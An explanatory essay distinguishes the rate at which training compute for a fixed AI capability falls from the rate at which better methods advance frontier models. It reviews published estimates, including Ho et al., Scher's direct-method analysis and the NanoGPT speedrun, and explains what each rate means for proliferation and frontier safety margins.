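# Fixed-capability cost declines versus frontier-pushing algorithmic progress

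## Two rates of progress and the safety margins that depend on them

AI developers continually find better training algorithms and assemble better training data. These improvements can let a developer match last year's best model for less money, and they can let the richest developers build a model better than any before it. Researchers usually call both "algorithmic progress" and quote a single yearly figure. Planning for the dangers of AI requires a separate figure for each, because different safety margins depend on them.

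The first safety margin is the *proliferation buffer*, the time between the first appearance of a capability and the date when a given class of actors can obtain it. When a model first shows a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, probably only a few companies can build that model. Some years later, many others can. The buffer's length depends on the class of actor, because a rival company, a university laboratory and an individual with a gaming computer can obtain the capability at different dates.

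The second margin is the *frontier buffer*, the gap left below the threshold for dangerous capabilities so that the best models do not cross it before the next assessment. Developers test their best models at intervals, and the models keep improving between tests. A developer who wants to act before a model becomes dangerous therefore has to act while the test results are still some way below the threshold. The buffer is measured in capability, or in the compute needed to reach that capability, whereas a proliferation buffer is measured in months or years.

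The size of the first margin depends on how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. The second depends on how fast better methods improve the best models and how fast developers add computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of the yearly fall in compute for a given capability that range from 3x to 60x. The effect of better methods on the best models is even harder to measure, and it may not match the rate at which compute requirements fall.

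### Compute, capability and the frontier

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, using a very large body of data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better (log-perplexity is the same quantity). *Post-training* then turns this base model into an assistant or an agent, using methods such as reinforcement learning.

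Capability is harder to measure. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but a benchmark that suits one generation of models is often too easy for the next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, fitted so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal, and higher the more its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI applies the same method to data it keeps up to date to produce a single capability score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

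A single score for overall capability hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability implied, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Dangerous capabilities are also specific skills, so a general score is only a rough guide to any one of them.

The *frontier* is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. The name is slightly misleading because the term also covers gains from better data. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI prefers "software progress" for this reason and suspects that data accounts for much of the gain.

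### Effective compute and the experiment nobody ran

A developer can improve a model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. *Effective compute* combines the two by multiplying actual training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become ten times more efficient since 2023, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 terms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes it as the increase in raw computation that would give the same performance without algorithmic innovation. According to the paper, the actual compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5x a year since 2010. If efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute would grow 13.5x a year.

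Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI, made an early attempt to define the idea carefully in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their best-known result is that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in neural networks, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later objected that the figure is sensitive to the choice of benchmark and performance threshold.

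The AlexNet figure concerns an old capability, and people actually trained the classifiers that matched it with less compute. For the best models of 2018, Hernandez and Brown defined the gain by comparing the compute those models took with the compute it would have taken to scale up the 2012 models until they were equally capable. They define scaling up as adding compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

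The definition therefore contains a counterfactual about what a 2012 method would have done with hundreds of thousands of times more compute, which nobody tried. If somebody had, later researchers could have compared that expensive model with its cheaper successors, and the result would have been an ordinary measurement of falling costs. Hernandez and Brown considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a very large compute budget, but dropped the question because nobody could observe the answer.

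*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* estimates that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. It multiplies the 300,000-fold growth in the compute those runs used by a 25-fold improvement in efficiency at AlexNet-level performance. The paper marks this estimate as more speculative than the rest of its findings. The 25-fold figure is the weakest part, because it measures how much less compute later developers needed to reach an old capability, but the calculation applies it to the newest and largest systems. Substituting one rate for the other in this way causes trouble in safety planning.

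Hernandez and Brown thought that the substitution made their estimate too low. The first system to show a capability may depend on a breakthrough that saves an enormous amount of compute, and the saving never appears in the data because nobody built the less efficient version. For example, if a developer had scaled up DQN, an early game-playing network, until it matched the Go program AlphaGo, this could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more. If they are right, efficiency may improve faster before a capability appears than after it, contrary to the more common expectation that progress is slower at the frontier. The argument is hard to settle because the less efficient systems needed to measure the effect were never built.

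Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute, partly solve this problem. Researchers train a series of small models with the old method, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they want to study. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) draws conclusions about training runs of 10²³ FLOP from experiments no larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, an extrapolation that Epoch AI calls heroic. Estimates of progress at the frontier depend on such extrapolation far more than estimates of falling costs do.

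### How capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

The two uses of an improvement have a simple formal model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start with an actor who invests *i* dollars in training compute. Hardware price performance, *f_h*, converts the dollars into a budget of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, then converts the operations into performance, *p*:

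p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a quantitative metric, such as loss on a test set. A capability is something the model can do in the real world, like solving coding problems, and it may appear abruptly even while performance improves smoothly. Over time, a dollar buys more operations, and the same number of operations yields a better model.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of at least 200-fold. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months. Over four years, that comes to a factor of 4 from hardware and about 40 from algorithms, or about 160 combined, which is reasonably close to the observed drop. Treating the whole fall in cost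 as a fall in training compute would therefore overstate the contribution of better algorithms several times over.

An improvement in either function moves the whole curve of performance against investment. The curve shifts to the left because the same performance now costs less. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*, since it lets more actors reach that performance. The curve also shifts upward because the same investment now buys more performance, which they call the *performance effect*. They took this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which introduced it for data. A better method can reach a given performance with fewer examples, or a higher performance with the same number.

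Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors with different budgets: a large compute investor who tries to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic with very little money. Some capability X requires a level of performance that none of them can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual. All three improve throughout, so by the time the individual has X, the large investor is well past it.

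For illustration, suppose the large investor, the secondary actor and the individual use 10²⁶, 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP per training run, X requires 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods of year zero, and efficiency rises tenfold a year. The large investor then reaches X after one year, the secondary actor after three and the individual after five. When the secondary actor reaches X in year three, the large investor has 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute, which is a hundred times what X requires and, as at the start, a hundred times what the secondary actor has. If efficiency rose a hundredfold a year instead, the secondary actor would trail by one year rather than two, but the large investor would still have a hundred times as much effective compute.

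The model's main conclusion is that large investors can keep their lead even as capabilities spread. Dangerous capabilities probably follow the same course, appearing first in the models of the biggest spenders and later in many others. Pilz and colleagues infer that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They also expect that the leaders can use their better models for defence, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this works everywhere, since in biotechnology an attacker with a weaker model may keep the advantage.

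The biggest spenders usually reach a capability first, but there are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. Specialised biological tools like this could matter for weapons design while using far less compute than frontier models.

The simple version of the model also assumes that each actor's investment stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. Spending has grown. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Such growth is concentrated among the largest investors and widens their lead. New methods also spread unevenly. OpenAI published the architecture and training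 details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4.

When the third assumption fails, the buffer becomes shorter instead. A developer may release an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, or a thief may steal the parameters. Either event can give a capability to actors who would not have been able to afford the training run for years, and neither can be reversed. If leaks and releases remain possible, a proliferation buffer based only on training costs is therefore an upper limit on the time available.

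Performance can also approach a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement there has almost no value. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and small actors catch up with the leaders. A single efficiency figure would then be misleading, though Pilz and colleagues don't say how common such cases are. The curves in their model are conceptual, and they make no empirical claim about the slopes.

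### Catch-up and frontier progress

The access effect and the performance effect each have a yearly rate. The *catch-up rate* is the factor by which the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. At a catch-up rate of 10x, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP this year takes 10²⁵ next year. In principle, measuring this rate requires only the release dates, scores and training compute of real models.

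Followers, unlike pioneers, know that the capability is possible and can use existing models to produce training data. The catch-up rate includes the effect of both advantages, as it should if the purpose is to predict when followers will reach the capability.

The *frontier rate* is the factor by which better methods alone multiply the effective compute of the best models each year. It excludes growth in actual compute, which planners must account for separately. In the earlier illustration, where effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year, the frontier rate was 3x and the remaining 4.5x came from bigger training runs. A cap on the size of training runs would stop the growth from bigger runs but might leave much of the growth from better methods in place.

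A third number, the *inference price*, often comes up in the same discussions. It is what a user pays to run a finished model, per token (a word or a piece of one) or per completed task. It can also fall quickly for a fixed level of capability, but it reflects chip design and competition between sellers as well as the quality of methods. It concerns people who use a model, while the catch-up rate concerns people who train one.

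Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, draws a parallel distinction in policy between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". A policy with a frontier target covers the largest and most expensive systems of the day, which regulators can find by tracking the biggest computing clusters. A policy with a fixed-capability target is meant to control a set level of skill, such as enough to help a novice attack the power grid. This puts regulators in a much worse position, because the number of actors they have to watch keeps growing. Toner compares it to a world in which a nuclear weapon takes less uranium each year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion.

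Toner therefore considers it a mistake to try to keep a capability from terrorists indefinitely, and thinks it better to use the time before it spreads, which Toner calls the "adaptation buffer". Governments could use this time to screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment, for instance. An adaptation buffer is similar to a proliferation buffer, but it starts once there is a clear forecast that the capability is coming, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the adaptation buffer but not the proliferation buffer.

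Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this interval the "critical period" and expect it to be short. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, reaches a similar view from an economic model in which each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, so a control regime can weaken even if nobody changes the policy. Export controls and rules on cloud computing raise the cost again, which delays the spread of the capability for a limited time.

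### When one number describes both rates

There is a condition under which the distinction would not matter. Let a model's capability score *S* depend on its training compute *C* and on algorithmic efficiency *A*, with *A* = 1 at the reference date:

S = k log₁₀(A × C) + b

The product *A* × *C* is effective compute. The constant *k* is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in effective compute, and *b* sets the zero of the scale. Ho and colleagues use an equation of the same form, capability = *k* log(compute) + *b*, and let *b* rise as methods improve. Here *A* rises instead, which makes the two effects easier to see.

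If a new method multiplies efficiency by a factor *g*, the compute needed to reach the same score falls by the factor *g*, because *A* × *C* has to stay the same. This is the access effect. If the compute stays the same instead, the score rises by *k* log₁₀ *g*, which is the performance effect. On a graph of score against the logarithm of compute, the old and new lines are parallel, separated by log₁₀ *g* horizontally and *k* log₁₀ *g* vertically.

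If methods improve by a factor of *g* every year and the shift is parallel over the whole range of compute, the catch-up rate and the frontier rate both equal *g*. A researcher could then measure how quickly the compute needed for old capabilities falls, which is comparatively easy, and know from that how much improved methods add at the frontier.

Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose by roughly 12 points per tenfold increase in compute among models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. At that slope, a threefold gain in efficiency is worth 12 × log₁₀ 3 = 5.7 points, and a twentyfold gain is worth 12 × log₁₀ 20 = 15.6 points. If old capabilities were getting 20 times cheaper each year but better methods were adding only a factor of 3 at the frontier, a developer who used the first figure would leave about 16 points of headroom,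 ten more than algorithmic progress required. A developer who planned for a threefold gain when the gain at the frontier was twentyfold would leave ten points too few.

The slope is uncertain. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, Epoch AI found about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, which would make the same gains worth 8.1 and 22.1 points. Both slopes also come from comparing many models by different developers. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the methods' effect to compute and probably makes the slope too steep. Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this by estimating *k* within families of models that share one training recipe, but their main analysis had only three such families.

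Scores on a single benchmark also can't exceed 100%, and below 10²⁴ FLOP most models did little better on GPQA Diamond than random guessing, so a straight line can fit only between those two limits. A combined score such as the ECI suits the formula better, and the 12-point slope should serve only as an illustration.

### When the curves are not parallel

A method can violate the parallel-shift assumption in either direction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines a new algorithm's compute-equivalent gain as the compute the old algorithm needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the new one needs. An algorithm is scale-independent if this gain is the same for training runs of every size. A scale-dependent algorithm might have a gain of 2x for a small run and 1,000x for a very large one.

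The table shows four invented curves. The old method follows the formula with *k* = 12, and the best-funded developer can afford 10²⁶ FLOP. Between rows, each score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, old method | Score, parallel tenfold gain | Score, method that fades at scale | Score, method that needs scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 30 | 42 | 42 | 30 |
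| 10²⁵ | 42 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| 10²⁶ | 54 | 66 | 54 | 60 |

The previous derivation holds in full for the parallel gain. A score of 42 used to take 10²⁵ FLOP and now takes 10²⁴. A score of 54 also takes a tenth of the compute it did before, and the best model's score rises by 12 points.

The method that fades at scale also cuts the compute needed for a score of 42 by a factor of ten. It cuts the compute for a score of 48 by a factor of about three but does not reduce it for a score of 54, so the best-funded developer still scores 54 with 10²⁶ FLOP. If this were the only new method of the year, the catch-up rate would be 10x for the 42-point capability and the frontier rate would be 1x, meaning no progress. *Distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the obvious real candidate for such a method, since Epoch AI notes that it shifts the curve to the left without giving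 access to higher capabilities.

The method that needs scale, by contrast, doesn't change the compute needed for scores of 42 and below, so small developers notice no difference. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it raises the score from 54 to 60. The old method would have needed 3.2 times as much compute to reach 60, so the frontier rate for the year is 3.2x, while the catch-up rate for the 42-point capability is 1x. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two real methods of this kind.

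The two kinds of progress cannot be completely separate at the old record. If the new method reaches 60 points with 10²⁶ FLOP and its curve has no gaps, it must reach 54 points with less compute, in this case about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching last year's best score therefore takes 2.2 times less compute. The two measurements still differ here because one is how much less compute the new method needs to match the old record, the other is how much more the old method would need to match the new one, and the two methods' lines have different slopes. If the lines were parallel, the measurements would be equal.

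This also means that the catch-up rate varies by capability, and a figure from small or old models may not apply to the models that matter for safety. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress might change *k* as well as *b*, so that compute requirements could fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. They did not have enough data to test this in detail and presented their results assuming that scale makes no difference.

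Someone planning a safety margin would need to monitor different models for each of the two invented methods. The method that fades at scale would shorten the time before smaller actors reach a 42-point capability, but tests of the best models would show no change. The method that needs scale could raise the best models' scores by six points after their last assessment without any growth in compute, and a survey of cheap models would not detect the gain.

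## How fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls

Real data are messier than the invented curves. They are a scatter of models from different developers, often with only rough estimates of training compute. Epoch AI calls the two common ways of estimating a catch-up rate from such data "fancy statistics" and "lines on a graph".

The statistical method starts with an equation relating performance to compute and date. The researcher fits the equation's constants to the data and calculates the rate from them. This uses every model in the dataset, but the result is only as accurate as the equation. Most such equations also assume a parallel shift, so they give one rate for all capabilities.

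The direct method takes one capability level and lists the first model to reach it, then each later model that did so with less training compute than any earlier model that had reached it. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates gives the yearly fall. This requires no theory of how compute produces capability. However, only a few models qualify at any one level, so a single wrong compute estimate can change the slope of the line.

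### The historical baseline

The most widely quoted figure, 3x a year, comes from the statistical method. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered results for over 400 language models on three standard collections of text. About 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, had enough information to use. They measured performance by pretraining loss.

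Their equation extends a known scaling law, in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters (*N*) and more training data (*D*). Better methods act as if they multiplied both:

L = A / (N e^(nt))^α + B / (D e^(dt))^β

Here *L* is the loss and *t* is the number of years since a reference date. The rates *n* and *d* describe how quickly better methods reduce the parameters and data needed for a given loss, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for that loss falls by a factor of e^(n+d) each year. For example, if better methods halved the parameters needed every 24 months and the data needed every 12 months, they would halve the compute every 8 months.

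Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that was good at predicting the results of models left out of the fit. It implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7x reduction per year (1.8x to 6.3x). Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of equation. Epoch AI reports a later calculation with updated data that gave an interval of 1.5x to 64x per year, which is also wider than the first.

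From 2014 to 2023, the estimated rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold in that time, so bigger training runs account for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The paper also compares pairs of well-known models and attributes 60–95% of the improvement in loss to scaling and 5–40% to better methods.

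Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold saving. The dataset contains no pair of models that shows even a 10,000-fold saving, probably because early researchers never trained language models with very large amounts of compute. The 3x figure covers only pretraining, and it combines gains from better data with gains from better use of the same data.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection. The equation gives every developer the same quality of methods on a given date, but Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory did not have equally good algorithms in 2025. Developers also probably consider the quality of their own methods when they decide how much data and compute to use.

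This can bias the estimate either way. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes improvements from the methods to the data, and the estimated rate is too low. But a developer with better methods may already be ahead and see no need for more data, which makes the estimate too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when better methods went with more data and 93% when they went with less.

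Some evidence suggests that the published figure is too high. To find *d*, the fit divides the effect of time by *β*, which measures how much extra data helps. Experiments that vary the data and keep the methods fixed give a *β* of about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. If 0.37 is correct, the fit's *d* is about nine times too large. If the same correction applied to the whole rate, a yearly fall of 3x would shrink to about 1.13x. Whitfill presents this as a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. Still, the Epoch AI survey, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

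### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia articles is weak evidence of whether a modern model can write software or solve a chemistry problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues therefore used their combined capability score, which also captures some of the gains from post-training.

A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 points on average in the researchers' three families of models with a shared training recipe, all versions of Meta's open-weight Llama. They found that better methods had added about 0.30 points a year to the most capable models. A year of better methods was therefore worth about 0.77 orders of magnitude of compute (0.30/0.39). Since 10^0.77 is about 6, their main estimate is a catch-up rate of 6x a year.

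The result depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate the value of compute. The estimate is 5x with the original Llama models and 4x with Llama 2, but 20x with Llama 3.1, with an interval of 7x to 50x. Extra compute helped less in the Llama 3.1 family, which leaves more of the industry's progress to be explained by better methods. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

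Fitting much the same data in other ways changes the estimated rate. For the most capable models, it fell to 2.7x when Ho and colleagues estimated the value of compute from all models at once instead of within families. It rose to 20x, with an interval of 7x to 40x, when they fitted compute and release date in one regression. Neither approach can cleanly separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

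The main estimate also excludes models that the researchers knew were distilled. This is reasonable for studying how a model's own training compute relates to its capability, but less so for measuring a catch-up rate, which should include what followers gain from existing models. The exclusion made little difference here, since the estimate was about 5x with distilled models included.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead measures capability by *time horizon*, a metric used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes in 50% of attempts. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a 1% increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%.

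This makes it possible to calculate the contribution of better methods by dividing growth in effective compute by growth in actual compute. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or 3.3x a year. Since they grow 0.45% for each 1% increase in effective compute, effective compute had to grow roughly 14x a year. If actual compute grew 4.5x a year, better methods contributed the other 3x. Using compute estimates for the models that METR tested, Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5x, with a 95% interval of about 1.9x to 37x.

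The estimate rests on only two model families. It also describes the gains that better methods brought to new models as time horizons grew, rather than the training compute that followers saved in reaching an old capability. It therefore measures the catch-up rate only if the curves shift in parallel.

### The direct method and its outliers

An early study of image classifiers suggests that the direct method can be unreliable near record accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculated how fast the compute needed for a given accuracy had fallen at several levels of accuracy. At 60%, the compute halved every 7.7 months, which is about 3x a year. At 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a fall of roughly 250,000x a year. Image recognition presumably did not improve that quickly, and the trend line near the record was based on few models over a short period.

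Ho and colleagues had the same trouble when they used the direct method on language models to check their main result. For each 0.3-point band of capability, they tracked how the lowest training compute on record fell over time. The median decline across bands was about 10x a year, but individual bands ranged from 2x to 400x. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300x, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which covers mostly the same capabilities, gave 10x. They judged the method quite unreliable and put it in an appendix.

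GPT-5 and Grok 4 show how the extreme values arise. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with an estimated five times less training compute. If that were a trend, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, xAI had used compute inefficiently, and the month between the releases had little to do with the difference.

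### Scher's estimate

The most detailed use of the direct method is MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks and is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

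Scher studied models released from 2023 to 2025 and set capability levels five points apart on the index. The main analysis used only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely". In the table, a record-setter is a model that reached the level with less compute than any before it. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates Scher found by removing one record-setter at a time and redrawing the line.

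| Index score reached | Models in the data | Record-setters | Yearly fall in compute | Yearly fall with one record-setter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16x | 9x to 22x |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70x | 1.2x to 10 million x |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11x | 8x to 13x |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9x | 8x to 33x |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210x | 50x to 320x |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17x | 14x to 26x |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26x | 21x to 9,500x |
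| 40 | 22 | 6 | 17x | 9x to 17,000x |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000x | 3,300x to 210,000x |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2x | – |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11x | – |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6x | – |

The median is 16x a year. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of the slopes, using subjective weights that favoured the middle levels and were zero for scores of 50 and above. The result was 57x, rounded to "60×" in the title. After also considering earlier research, Scher's overall estimate for the next year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

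The median is more trustworthy than the mean, because the 45-point level, with its implausible 30,000x, supplies almost a third of the weighted total. Without that level, the weighted mean drops to about 25x, while the median hardly changes. The line for that level covers only seven months and starts with Grok 3. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reached 45 points and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used much less compute. Scher acknowledged that an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress had not happened in that week.

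The lowest levels have a different problem. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, because weaker models from before 2023 lacked a score or a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scored 8.3 but had no compute estimate. The lines for these levels therefore start at far too much compute, which probably makes the fall look too steep.

Errors in the compute estimates have a similar effect, because the method always uses the model with the lowest estimated training compute. An early version of the analysis gave a decline of about 200x a year, mainly because of wrong entries for two models. Scher corrected those entries and checked by hand other models that strongly affected the result.

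As a sanity check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and did better on benchmarks. That 11-fold saving corresponds to roughly 47x a year, not counting the better performance. This is close to the 57x-a-year trend, under which an 11-fold saving would take 7.1 months.

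But the newer model costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens during the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model. Scher put the cost of running the tests at about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one.

### The objections

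One commenter on Scher's post argued that the high figures came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. The commenter thought the rate of catching up with models like these should be estimated separately from the rate of catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

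When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but preferred the median because removing one or two models still changed the mean a lot. Scher conceded that the data left out OpenAI's o1, which had no good compute estimate. It would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, so including it would have made the line start lower and fall less steeply.

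The tests in the last column of the table partly support Scher. Every level up to 45 points, except the 10-point level with its three record-setters, still shows a fall of at least 8x a year when any single record-setter is left out. However, the upper ends of the ranges run into the thousands or millions at four of the nine levels. The tests are therefore much better evidence that the rate was above 3x a year than for any particular higher number.

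A second objection was that the scores make newer models look better than they are. Developers increasingly train with well-known benchmarks in mind, and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher agreed that both were important limitations but did not correct for them. The index also includes tests of software tool use, which almost nobody trained models for in 2023. Older models may therefore score badly because they lack this training rather than ability, which would make later models' gains look larger than they were.

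The critic also objected to comparing reasoning models with older ones on training compute alone, because reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Scher replied that reasoning training is a real improvement in methods, as the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) was. Scher added that running costs matter little if the worry is misuse, and cited a study in which models found ways to break into software at about $24 per success. The critic answered that running costs do matter for most economically valuable tasks.

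Which of them is right depends on the purpose. Running costs matter for predicting when a capability will become cheap to use, but they can be ignored in predicting when a group could train a dangerous model, as long as the group could afford them. Both thought 3x was too low an estimate of the catch-up rate.

Scher and the critic also made testable forecasts. In September 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute used for a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13 times less, with an interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

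Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so a score of 65 on the current version isn't the same target. The forecast can only be checked against a model with a score on the old version and a credible compute estimate. Even then, the result probably wouldn't show whether Scher or the critic had the better estimate, because the critic's whole interval lies inside Scher's.

### A race to a fixed loss

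The NanoGPT speedrun avoids most of these measurement problems. It is an open contest to train a small language model (about 124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as fast as possible. All contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same collection of web text, and each record comes with its full training code. Researchers therefore don't need to estimate compute or put old and new models on a common scale.

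METR (2026) analysed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, as the record training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds by May 2026.

A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5x a year, but progress was very uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and hardly moved until July. From January 2025 to March 2026, the speedup was only about 1.9x a year.

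The early speedups came mostly from improvements that had already been published. The 45-minute starting point was a reconstruction of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained in 2019, so the first contestants had five years of these improvements to add. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work another 3-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6-fold.

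Spreading the gain over the years since 2019 is therefore more reasonable. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* does this and gets about 1.6x a year for fixed model size and data. Nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 came from using the hardware better, so training time is a good proxy for compute here. Better training data, which the contest doesn't allow, might add another factor of ten over the whole period, which would raise the rate to about 2.2x a year.

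Estimates based on dollar cost give a similar figure. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the code the speedrun is based on, says the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in early 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a 600-fold drop in seven years, or 2.5x a year. Part of the drop came from cheaper hardware. If computing power became about ten times cheaper over that period, methods and data account for the remaining 60-fold, or 1.8x a year.

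These results come from a very small model. Some of the speedrun's tricks work only at that size, but others have spread to much larger models. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, for example, adopted Muon, an optimizer that came out of the contest. Methods that work only at large scale don't show up in the speedrun. The rate for large models could therefore be much higher than the speedrun's low rate, which is a poor basis for predicting how soon a frontier capability will spread.

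### A claim of fifty times less compute

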